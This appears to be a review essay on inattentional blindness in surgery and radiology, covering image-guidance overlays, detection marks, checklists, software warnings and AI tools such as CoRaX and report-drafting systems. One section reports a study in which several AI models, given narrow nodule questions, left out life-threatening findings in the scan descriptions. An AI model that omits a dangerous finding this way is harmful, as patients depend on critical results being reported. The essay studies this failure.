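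Some overlays are solid and hide what is behind them. Others use a wire mesh or faint contours that the surgeon can switch on when needed. Guidance can also appear on a separate screen, which leaves the endoscope picture unchanged but gives the surgeon two screens to watch.

### The screw and the optic nerve

Hults and colleagues review two experiments by Dixon and colleagues. In the first, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model head. Dixon's team had planted a screw there and draped an optic nerve into the sinus, a dangerous complication for a surgeon to overlook. The table shows how many participants said they had noticed each object when asked about it by name.

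| Noticed | Standard view | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| At least one of them | 12 of 17 (71%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The groups are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide (P = 0.0003 by Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 31 to 81 percentage points. The overlay outlined the optic nerves, among other structures, but none of the 15 people using it reported the misplaced nerve.

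The last row is the safest comparison, because a surgeon who spots one object may start looking for others. The counts imply that only two people with the standard view noticed both objects. About three would be expected if noticing one did not affect noticing the other.

People using the overlay navigated more accurately, and someone who steers straight to the target may have the screw on the screen for less time than someone who wanders. Part of the drop in detection could therefore come from having less time to see the screw rather than from a change in attention.

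### Overlay or second screen

The second experiment by Dixon's team largely avoids that problem. Fifty otolaryngologists and residents with endoscopic experience did a similar task with the same kinds of unexpected object. Half saw the guidance drawn on the endoscope picture, and half saw the same guidance on a second monitor. Neither group navigated better than the other.

Fifteen of the 25 people with the second monitor (60%) noticed the screw, compared with eight of the 25 with the overlay (32%). Only one person with the overlay and nobody with the second monitor noticed the optic nerve. Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve stood out less than it had in the first experiment. When asked openly whether they had seen anything unusual, seven people with the second monitor and four with the overlay said yes.

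The difference for the screw could be due to chance (P = 0.09). An experiment of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a true drop from 60% to 32%, so the result is weak support for an effect of drawing guidance on the picture, and is not evidence against one. The experiment also had no group without guidance, so it can't show how guidance compares with none.

In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015) asked 50 novices, all medical students or junior doctors, to find an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) at the base of the brain in a model head. One group had no image guidance. The unexpected object was a surgical clip.

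| Guidance | Noticed the clip |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Three scan views on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay, always on | 2 of 10 |
| Wire-mesh overlay, always on | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay, on demand | 4 of 10 |

Fourteen of the 40 guided novices (35%) noticed the clip, compared with nine of the ten unguided novices (90%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.003). The model contained only one clip, so these results avoid the complication of having two unexpected objects.

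The evidence comparing types of guidance is much weaker. Marcus and colleagues conclude that the wire mesh and the on-demand overlay reduced inattentional blindness compared with the solid overlay, but this rests on a difference of two people out of ten, which would occur by chance more than half the time.

Six of the ten novices with guidance on a separate screen missed the clip, even though nothing covered it. Covering the object therefore can't be the only way that guidance causes misses. These novices may have been looking at the other screen, or they may have followed the guidance and stopped examining the rest of the scene. They may also have had the clip in view for less time, because every form of guidance shortened both the task and the instrument's path. A fair comparison would keep the clip in view equally long for every group.

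### The largest experiment found no clear effect

Hughes-Hallett's own experiment did keep the view constant. Seventy-three surgeons and surgical trainees, with an average of eight years' postgraduate experience, watched the same 102-second video of a robot-assisted kidney operation. A swab was visible near the edge of the picture for 40 seconds, and a suture in the centre for three seconds. Participants were randomly assigned to see a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none, and either to simply watch or to count the movements of two instruments.

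When asked about the swab by name, 12 of the 49 surgeons with an overlay (24%) said they had seen it, compared with seven of the 24 without one (29%). About 90% of each group had seen the suture. Counting had a far larger effect on whether surgeons noticed the swab. Three of the 39 who counted noticed it (8%), compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched (47%). Counting made no difference to how many noticed the suture.

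Hughes-Hallett concludes that the effect of the overlay is negligible next to that of task load. The second half of that claim is well supported, but the first needs some care. His published totals make it possible to work out how many surgeons noticed the swab in each combination:

| | No overlay | Either overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6 of 11 (55%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Counting movements | 1 of 13 (8%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

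Almost none of the surgeons who were counting saw the swab, so an overlay could hardly lower their detection rate. Only the 34 who just watched could show much of an effect, and they noticed the swab somewhat less often with an overlay. In so small a group, a difference of that size is weak evidence for or against an effect. Hughes-Hallett chose the sample size to detect the effect of counting, after a pilot in which four of eight surgeons noticed the swab while watching and none of eight did while counting.

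Across all 73 surgeons, the 95% confidence interval for the overlay's effect runs from a drop of 27 percentage points to a rise of 15. The results are therefore consistent with moderate harm, but not with harm as large as Dixon's first experiment found. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two studies.

The surgeons tended to agree that the overlay impaired their ability to appreciate everything in the scene, with a median rating of six on a seven-point scale, but the counts only weakly support this.

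### Did the equipment keep surgeons too busy?

Hughes-Hallett's explanation for the disagreement is that surgeons in the earlier experiments had to operate the guidance system as well as look at it, whereas surgeons watching a video had no equipment to manage. Operating the system meant keeping a tracked probe and a reference frame in a tracking camera's line of sight, which could use up the attention that people unfamiliar with the equipment needed to notice a screw.

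The counting results show that task load can have this effect, but other evidence in the same thesis fits the explanation poorly. Hughes-Hallett reviewed five studies that measured how demanding surgeons found a procedure with and without guidance. In two of them, both by Dixon's group, surgeons rated the work as more demanding without guidance. In one of these, the average effort rating was 9.1 without guidance and 3.7 with it. The other three studies found no significant difference. If guidance makes the work feel easier, or no harder, it seems unlikely to exhaust people's attention. However, a rating of the whole procedure might not reflect a brief difficulty with the equipment just as the screw came into view.

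The result of Dixon's second experiment is also hard to explain by equipment alone. The group with the overlay noticed the screw less often even though both groups navigated with the same information, but that difference is statistically uncertain.

Another possible explanation is that people treat guidance differently when they act on it than when they only watch it. The surgeons in the video experiment could ignore the overlay because they had nothing to find or cut. Dixon's participants needed the overlay to reach the target, so they had good reason to keep their attention on the outlines. No experiment has separated this explanation from the one about equipment. Doing so would require surgeons to steer with an overlay that needs no handling.

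Better alignment alone does not seem to remove an overlay's drawbacks. In *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019), 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders in a simulator, where the computer could align the overlay perfectly. Surgeons with either an overlay or an unaligned picture beside the main view caused fewer perforations and serious complications than surgeons without guidance. The picture beside the main view worked better than the overlay, and surgeons found it less distracting. The trial measured injuries, not whether surgeons noticed unexpected objects, so it is evidence only about distraction.

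### Cues for soldiers, pilots and drivers

A surgical overlay adds anatomy to the picture, whereas a CAD mark only points to a place. Military researchers have studied cues more like CAD marks. In *Target cuing in visual search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) ran two experiments with see-through helmet-mounted displays, which show computer symbols over the wearer's view of the world. People searched a simulated landscape for targets, some of which the display cued. The experiments varied whether people expected a target and how closely the cue was tied to the outside scene rather than the screen.

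The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from an uncued target that mattered more. Similarly, a circled nodule on a lung scan could draw attention away from a more urgent breast mass. However, participants knew the uncued target had high priority, so they also knew it might appear. It was rare but not wholly unexpected, which makes the experiments closer to a test of incidental findings than to the gorilla experiment.

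Later work on cueing has studied the computer's mistakes. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people searched a room of 48 objects for one they had just been shown, either unaided or with headset cues that were occasionally wrong. Everyone knew exactly what to look for, so the experiment corresponds to searching for a nodule that the software failed to mark.

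In cockpits, how much an overlay impairs detection seems to depend on how unexpected the event is. A meta-analysis from 2000, cited by Hughes-Hallett, found that head-up displays had little or no effect on what pilots noticed, except for entirely unexpected events during the final approach. Hults and colleagues describe a similar pattern with head-mounted displays, in which pilots kept closer to the intended flight path but more often missed critical events they had not expected. They also cite a study in which drivers using an augmented-reality display were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road.

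If the same holds for radiology, an experiment on unmarked nodules could find little harm even if the software's marks made readers miss a guidewire left in a patient. Readers expect nodules and keep some attention free for them whether or not the software marks any.

### How far the results apply to marks on scans

The surgical results probably overstate the effect of a few circles. A solid overlay can physically cover an object, and a second screen takes the eyes off the scene, but a thin circle around a nodule does neither. Circles do, like overlays, direct attention to one part of the picture, and the results with military cues suggest that this alone can make people miss unexpected objects.

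The tasks also differ in how much the viewer controls what comes into view. A surgeon's path determines what appears on the screen, so guidance that shortens the path also removes chances to notice things. On a chest X-ray, the whole image is visible from the start. CT is somewhere in between, because a radiologist could jump between marked slices and pass quickly over those containing the breast mass.

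The results on task load may transfer better than those on overlays because they don't depend on a particular display. They support the concern that judging false marks leaves less attention for unexpected findings. They are weaker evidence that software could free attention by finding the nodules, because Hughes-Hallett added a task rather than removing one from surgeons who were already busy.

Position seems to matter in both settings. Busy surgeons still noticed the suture in the middle of the scene but missed the swab at its edge. More of the radiologists searching for nodules noticed swollen lymph nodes inside the chest than noticed a much larger tumour outside the chest wall. The suture is an imperfect comparison, though, because the instruments in the video handled it, so anyone counting the instruments' movements had to look there.

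The choice of object limits all of these comparisons. Hughes-Hallett argues that people may overlook a screw in a sinus because it doesn't belong there, and critics raise a similar objection to the gorilla in the lung. His own test used swabs and sutures, which are routine in an operation. This makes the test more realistic, but it is less certain that the objects were strictly unexpected.

An experiment with about 46 radiologists in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one seen in surgery. This assumes that 60% of readers would notice an unexpected object without marks and 32% would notice it with them, the same rates as for the screw in the second-monitor and overlay conditions.

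## What reduces these misses?

Naming a finding in a list of things to look for reduces misses more than anything else researchers have tried. Nearly every radiologist noticed the breast mass when Williams and colleagues listed it among the possible findings, but no list can include everything. A short checklist of general reminders made no visible difference, and warnings about the software did not measurably reduce how often readers missed cancers it left unmarked. AI that covers more kinds of abnormality finds many that radiologists leave out of their reports, but in most studies the radiologists couldn't see its output.

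### General reminders

A checklist can prompt a reader who is about to move on to look again at the places they skipped. Lavender and Greer (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, tested a short checklist with 32 radiologists at three cancer centres in Guangzhou, China. The radiologists marked nodules on the same seven chest CTs that Williams and colleagues had used, the last of which contained the breast mass. After each scan, 18 of them answered three yes/no questions on their phones about whether they had followed their usual search patterns, whether they had checked their blind spots, and whether they were satisfied with their search. The other 14 had no checklist.

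| | Checklist | No checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the breast mass | 78% | 79% |
| Missed the swollen lymph nodes | 42% | 50% |
| Nodules found | 55% | 62% |
| Time for the whole task | 22.8 min | 22.2 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Lavender and Greer planned to test 128 radiologists but recruited a quarter of that number, so the 95% confidence interval for the breast mass runs from a drop of about 30 percentage points to a rise of about 28. Even with the full sample, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, such as a fall from 79% to 56%.

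On the checklist after the last scan, all 18 radiologists said they had followed their search patterns, and 16 said they had checked their blind spots. Since 14 of the 18 missed the mass, at least 12 missed it and also reported checking their blind spots. A general reminder to check blind spots works only if readers know which areas they tend to neglect, and a radiologist searching the lungs may not think of the breast as one of them.

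Lavender and Greer suggest that the checklist may even have distracted the radiologists, because they had to switch between a tablet and a phone. Most were residents, and they read an average of about 180 scans a week, so some may have ticked the boxes without much thought.

Longer checklists have had mixed results. In one experiment that Lavender and Greer describe, 40 medical students read 18 chest X-rays, and those with a detailed list of anatomical areas and commonly missed diagnoses found more abnormalities. Working through the list took a lot of time. In another study, a checklist-style report form for CT scans of the face and jaw did not improve the reporting of overlooked disease.

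Lavender and Greer also point to mindfulness training, which doesn't require a list. In a pilot study, young neurosurgeons who took an eight-week course made fewer inattentional-blindness errors than a control group. Eight weeks is a lot of time for a hospital to commit on the evidence of one pilot.

### Answering for every possible target

A laboratory task helps explain why specific prompts work better than general ones. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) had people without medical training memorize photographs of three objects and the names of three categories, such as animals or hats, then search displays of 4 to 12 objects for any of these targets. The photographs represented the abnormality a doctor has asked about, and the categories represented incidental findings, which radiologists know they should report but can't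 picture exactly. In earlier work with this task, people missed 37% of the category targets when these appeared in 10% of displays, and 4% of the photographed objects.

The team tried three strategies, with 11 or 12 people in each experiment:

| Strategy | Category targets missed |
|---|---|
| Occasional reminders, three categories | 30% |
| Occasional reminders, one category | 26% |
| One answer for the photographs, then one for the categories | 35% |
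| A separate answer for each of the six targets | 18% |

For the reminders, every tenth display had a box around one object, usually a category target, and people only had to say whether it was a target. They correctly identified 98% of the boxed targets, but in the ordinary displays they missed as many targets as they did without reminders. They evidently remembered the categories and could recognize an animal or a hat when it was pointed out, so the problem arose during the search.

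Asking for two answers failed because people hardly searched again. They took a little over two seconds to answer about the photographs and about one second for the categories. Kunar's participants also hardly searched again when boxes appeared after their first answer, so asking people a second question does not guarantee that they will look again.

Only the full list reduced misses, and it raised the average time per display to 8.5 seconds. Each line on the list took nearly 0.9 seconds. At that pace, a list of 50 possible findings would add about 43 seconds to the reading of a scan, even without extra searching. Nartker and colleagues expect that clinicians would rebel against having to give an answer for every possible abnormality.

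The list may also account for only part of the drop in misses from 30% to 18%. Category targets appeared in 18% of displays in the experiment with the full list, compared with 10% in the others, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the team's earlier work, misses of category targets fell from 37% to 23% when those targets became as common as the photographed objects. The 30% and 18% miss rates also come from different groups of people.

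A cheaper option would be for radiologists to look at the image with no particular question in mind before reading why the patient had it taken. Some clinicians told Nartker and colleagues that they do this. A radiologist who did so with a lung scan would not yet be looking for nodules, and might be more likely to notice a mass in the breast. Nartker and colleagues propose testing the idea in a future experiment. The approach would not suit lung screening, where the radiologist knows the question before opening the scan.

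### Warning readers about the software

Hospitals can warn readers that the software makes mistakes. The warning costs almost nothing and could make readers search beyond the marks. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, which reports three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. Red boxes marked 60% of the masses correctly, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

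In the first experiment, half the group read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms.

The next warning, which was much blunter, told people that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. Half of the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (P = 0.04), and did not miss more of the correctly marked ones. When a cancer had no box, the warning made no measurable difference.

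In the third experiment, Kunar and Watson used the same instructions with cancers in 10% of the images. The warning no longer reduced misses of any kind, but it reduced false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue.

The warning may have failed to help readers find cancers without a box because it was about the boxes. Telling readers that boxes are often wrong gives them a reason to doubt a box, but little information about what it means when an image has none. A more useful warning might state how many cancers the software leaves unmarked, but nobody in these experiments saw one.

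The comparison may also overstate the effect of a warning, because the other group was told to rely on the boxes and that instruction could account for some of the difference. Every reader had the software, so the experiments can't show whether warned readers did as well as they would have without it. Hospitals that have bought detection software are also unlikely to tell their radiologists to ignore it.

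### What the software displays when it finds nothing

When software finds nothing, it can display either no mark or a message that the image is clear. Patterson and Kunar compared these options in their experiments with written messages beside mammograms. The 152 participants, in four groups, each saw 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

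| Group | Message on flagged images | Message on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers overall when every image had a message than when only flagged images had one (P = 0.007). Messages on every image also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, as expected if reading "absent" led people to stop looking.

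The words "Cancer Absent" should not have mattered so much, because they gave the same information as no message. In both cases, 10 of the 190 unflagged images (5%) had a cancer, so people who relied only on the odds would have searched just as carefully with or without the message.

Group 1 saw a definite message when the software suspected cancer and nothing otherwise. This group had the fewest misses overall and about as many false alarms as the others, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the design in clinics. The evidence for the definite wording is weaker than the evidence for leaving unflagged images blank. In group 2, people missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those without a message. This is the opposite of what over-reliance would produce, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it.

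The result is relevant to commercial products that rate every examination. The Dutch radiologists in Gommers's experiments saw a risk category on each mammogram, and a low category is more like "Cancer Not Likely" than a blank screen. They spent less time on mammograms rated low risk. A department could hide low ratings until the radiologist has finished an unaided read, as it can with marks, but this would give up some of the time the software was meant to save.

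### Second looks guided by the reader's gaze

Ordinary detection software marks everything it classifies as suspicious, including what the radiologist has already reported. A system given the radiologist's report could mark only what the report is missing, which would leave fewer marks to judge. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents CoRaX, a system of this kind for chest X-rays.

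The radiologist reads the X-ray and dictates a report while an eye tracker records their gaze. CoRaX then works in three steps:

- It reduces the report to a short list of abnormalities and adds any that its own analysis suggests the radiologist left out.
- For each abnormality on the extended list, it predicts when during the reading the radiologist was looking at the relevant place.
- It takes the fixations from that interval, uses them to outline a region, and shows the region to the radiologist with the name of the missing abnormality.

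Suppose a report mentions an enlarged heart but not the fluid around the left lung. CoRaX adds "fluid" to the list, estimates that the radiologist looked at it between, say, the 12th and 14th seconds, and highlights the area they were looking at then. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion.

This design suits abnormalities that the radiologist looked at but either failed to recognize or dismissed. Awasthi and colleagues say they were targeting these errors. If the radiologist never looked near the abnormality, the recording contains no fixations that could be used to outline the right region. Many of the radiologists who missed the breast mass probably barely looked at it, so a system of this kind might do poorly in that situation.

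Researchers tested CoRaX on 271 X-rays with existing gaze recordings and reports, after deleting or negating 93 of the 332 abnormalities in the reports. CoRaX found 71 of the 93 (76%) and raised nine false alarms.

| Abnormality removed from the report | Identified by CoRaX |
|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 10 of 10 |
| Dense or hazy area in the lung | 23 of 26 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue | 14 of 19 |
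| Fluid around the lungs | 10 of 15 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 14 of 23 |

RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography* gives the correction rate as about 21% of errors, but that figure matches 71 out of all 332 abnormalities, including those that nobody had removed. In a harder test, the team removed abnormalities that were difficult to see. RSNA reports that CoRaX failed to correct 31 of these, and the reported percentages imply that CoRaX corrected roughly four in five.

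The simulated misses probably make the task too easy. The radiologists whose gaze was recorded had found and dictated these abnormalities, and only the text changed afterwards. They would have kept looking at each abnormality while they judged it. A radiologist who really misses something may glance at it for only a fraction of a second, which gives CoRaX much less gaze data.

No radiologist has used CoRaX on their own misses. RSNA reports that radiologists accepted almost 86% of its suggestions, but Awasthi and colleagues had defined a correct suggestion as one that the radiologist accepts. The acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how radiologists would respond to CoRaX in practice. They might reject correct suggestions, since de Hoop's readers rejected most of the correct circles on cancers they had missed.

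It is also unclear how much tracking the radiologist's gaze adds. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system, RADAR, that doesn't use an eye tracker. The radiologist draws boxes around abnormalities, software draws its own, and RADAR points to any software box that doesn't overlap one of the radiologist's. It found 78% of the abnormalities that the researchers had removed, about the same share as CoRaX, though on different X-rays.

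Only 44% of RADAR's suggestions were right, so for every 78 real misses it found, it raised about 99 false alarms. Vutukuri and colleagues argue that this moderate accuracy discourages over-reliance, but it could equally lead radiologists to dismiss the suggestions, as false circles seem to have done in de Hoop's experiment. CoRaX raised far fewer false alarms, but it covered only five kinds of abnormality, compared with RADAR's 14.

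### Can AI notice what nobody asked about?

General-purpose AI models can describe many kinds of abnormality, so they might catch findings that the radiologist doesn't expect and a nodule detector doesn't mark. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and showed that whether they catch such findings depends partly on their instructions.

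The main experiment in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* tested four models on 64 short written descriptions of scans. Three more models were tested on 24 of these descriptions. Each description included a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as free air in the abdomen or a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lungs and heart). Each prompt asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, a report of only the nodule, or all clinically significant findings.

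| Model | Reported the dangerous finding when given a nodule task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0–8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0–48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83–96% |

The ranges cover both nodule prompts. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and in one answer it wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" the finding. GPT-5's result for the detailed work-up is based on only nine scenarios because its other answers were empty.

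The dangerous finding was in the text of these scenarios, so the models did not omit it because they failed to detect it. Models told to report only the nodule were following the instruction when they left the finding out, though the result is unwelcome. The omissions after a request for a detailed work-up are more worrying, because a doctor could easily phrase a request that way without meaning to exclude an emergency. Answer length also seemed to matter. When given a single question about the nodule, models wrote very short answers and almost always left out the other finding. With three questions and longer answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it 88% of the time.

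A smaller experiment used pictures and was closer to the gorilla test. It added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked four models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, all four usually reported it. The experiment was rough, since two of the 12 original images were not X-rays.

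A second, open-ended check caught the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios where GPT-4o mini had left it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the check, with instructions to look for anything critical missing from the report. It raised three false alerts in 24 other scenarios that had no dangerous finding. Both models worked from the same written descriptions, so this result does not show that a model would catch a subtle mass on a real scan. The check is still an inexpensive precaution for a hospital that gives a general model narrow questions.

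### What AI found that radiologists had left out

Software with wider coverage can target an incidental finding even if the radiologist isn't looking for it. Real scans contain many such findings. In *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues (2026) started with 265 patients whose CT reports mentioned malignant lesions in the spine, and ran software on earlier scans whose reports had not mentioned any.

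In 37 patients, the software marked the same lesion on the earlier scan. A radiologist who reviewed those scans without the marks saw 25 of the lesions clearly, so the original radiologists had probably overlooked them. The reviewer did not identify the other 12, which the software marked on scans taken an average of 228 days before the lesions were first reported.

The 25 visible lesions are the better evidence of overlooked findings. The reviewer knew the study was about spinal lesions, but some of the original radiologists may have been reading the scans for other reasons. Fritzsche's team did not separate the scans by why doctors ordered them, so the results can't show how much that mattered.

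The study provides much less evidence about what the software would be like to use. The software marked something on 200 of the 265 earlier scans, but in 85 of these it marked a different place from the later lesion, and in 25 it marked a harmless change. Every patient went on to have a reported lesion, so the study can't show how often the software would raise false alarms in people who never develop one. Fifteen of the 37 patients had no later follow-up to confirm that the lesion was malignant. Fritzsche and colleagues work for Floy, the company that makes the software.

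A study at Northwell Health, a large American hospital network, used scans from routine care instead of selecting patients by outcome. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports that the researchers ran an Aidoc algorithm on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries and hid its alerts from the radiologists. Specialists then settled disagreements between the algorithm and the radiologists. The algorithm found 55 aneurysms that were not in the radiologists' reports and raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists found 30 that the algorithm had missed.

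Russo's percentages imply 195 confirmed aneurysms. The radiologists found 140 and the algorithm found 165, including 110 that both found. Any aneurysm that both missed is not counted, so the sensitivities of 72% for radiologists and 85% for the algorithm are somewhat too high.

The 55 aneurysms would increase the radiologists' total of 140 by 39%, but only if the radiologists accepted every correct alert and still found the 30 aneurysms that had no alert. Because the alerts were hidden, the study could not test either assumption. If radiologists who saw the alerts missed half of those 30, the gain would fall to 29%. If they relied entirely on the algorithm and missed all 30, they would find 165 aneurysms, 18% more than before, but 30 patients whose aneurysms they now catch would go undiagnosed.

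The benefit also varied within the network. The algorithm found 18 additional aneurysms among inpatients, with seven false alarms, but only four among outpatients, where false alarms outnumbered the additional aneurysms.

### Drafts that cover the whole scan

Newer systems draft the report, which lets them cover many kinds of abnormality. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* reported on 237,905 scans and X-rays that radiologists had already read without AI. For each of 50 conditions, the company's models found additional cases that expert radiologists confirmed, about 40% more on average. They found 50% more pancreatic masses on CT and 68% more fractures on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis.

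A fracture on an abdominal scan is often an incidental finding, so these figures are the broadest sign yet that AI can detect what radiologists were not looking for. They may overstate how many fractures radiologists missed, since some will have seen an old fracture and decided it wasn't worth reporting. They also come from the company that sells the system. Like the Northwell figures, they compare the models with radiologists who worked without AI.

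HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025) describes a Northwestern University study of AI-drafted reports in daily use. Radiologists took 160 seconds per X-ray with a draft and 189 without one. Reviewers who checked 800 of the readings found no difference in accuracy. That is reassuring about serious harm, but 800 readings are too few to detect a change in how often radiologists miss rare findings.

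The same system also screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothorax. HealthDay reports a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%, which implies roughly 100 false alerts. Reviewing so few would take radiologists little time. The system would still leave more than a quarter of the unexpected cases unflagged, and the screening figures don't show how many of those cases radiologists would have caught by themselves.

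In December 2026, Yesil wrote in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinicians who used Aidoc's First Read to help draft reports had 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on chest X-rays, in an evaluation of more than 20,000 images. If these figures are confirmed, they would be the first good evidence that a broad system reduces serious errors when radiologists use it. But Yesil names no journal or research team and does not explain what counted as a discrepancy or how the comparison group worked, so the figures deserve little weight for now.

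Total errors could also fall while one kind of error becomes more common. A radiologist with a draft is checking an algorithm's output, and if the draft doesn't mention the breast mass, nothing in it prompts them to look for it. Aidoc (2026) itself lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-drafted reports. To measure the harm, researchers would have to count the abnormalities that a draft leaves out and compare how often radiologists find them with and without the draft.

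### Which remedies have been tested on unexpected findings?

| Remedy | What people or software had to find | Did the readers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of general reminders | Breast mass on a lung scan | No |
| Mindfulness training | Unexpected errors or events | No |
| List that names the finding | Breast mass on a lung scan | Yes, once they saw the list |
| Separate answer for each target | Objects from memorized categories | Yes, as with incidental findings |
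| Warnings and changed messages | Cancers on mammograms | Yes |
| CoRaX and RADAR | Abnormalities removed from reports | No readers took part |
| Aneurysm and spine software | Aneurysms and spinal lesions | Readers never saw the marks during care |
| AI-drafted reports | All findings on a scan | A mixture |

Only the short checklist and the mindfulness course have been tested to see whether they help clinicians notice something they had no reason to expect. In both tests, the clinicians worked without an algorithm's marks on the screen.
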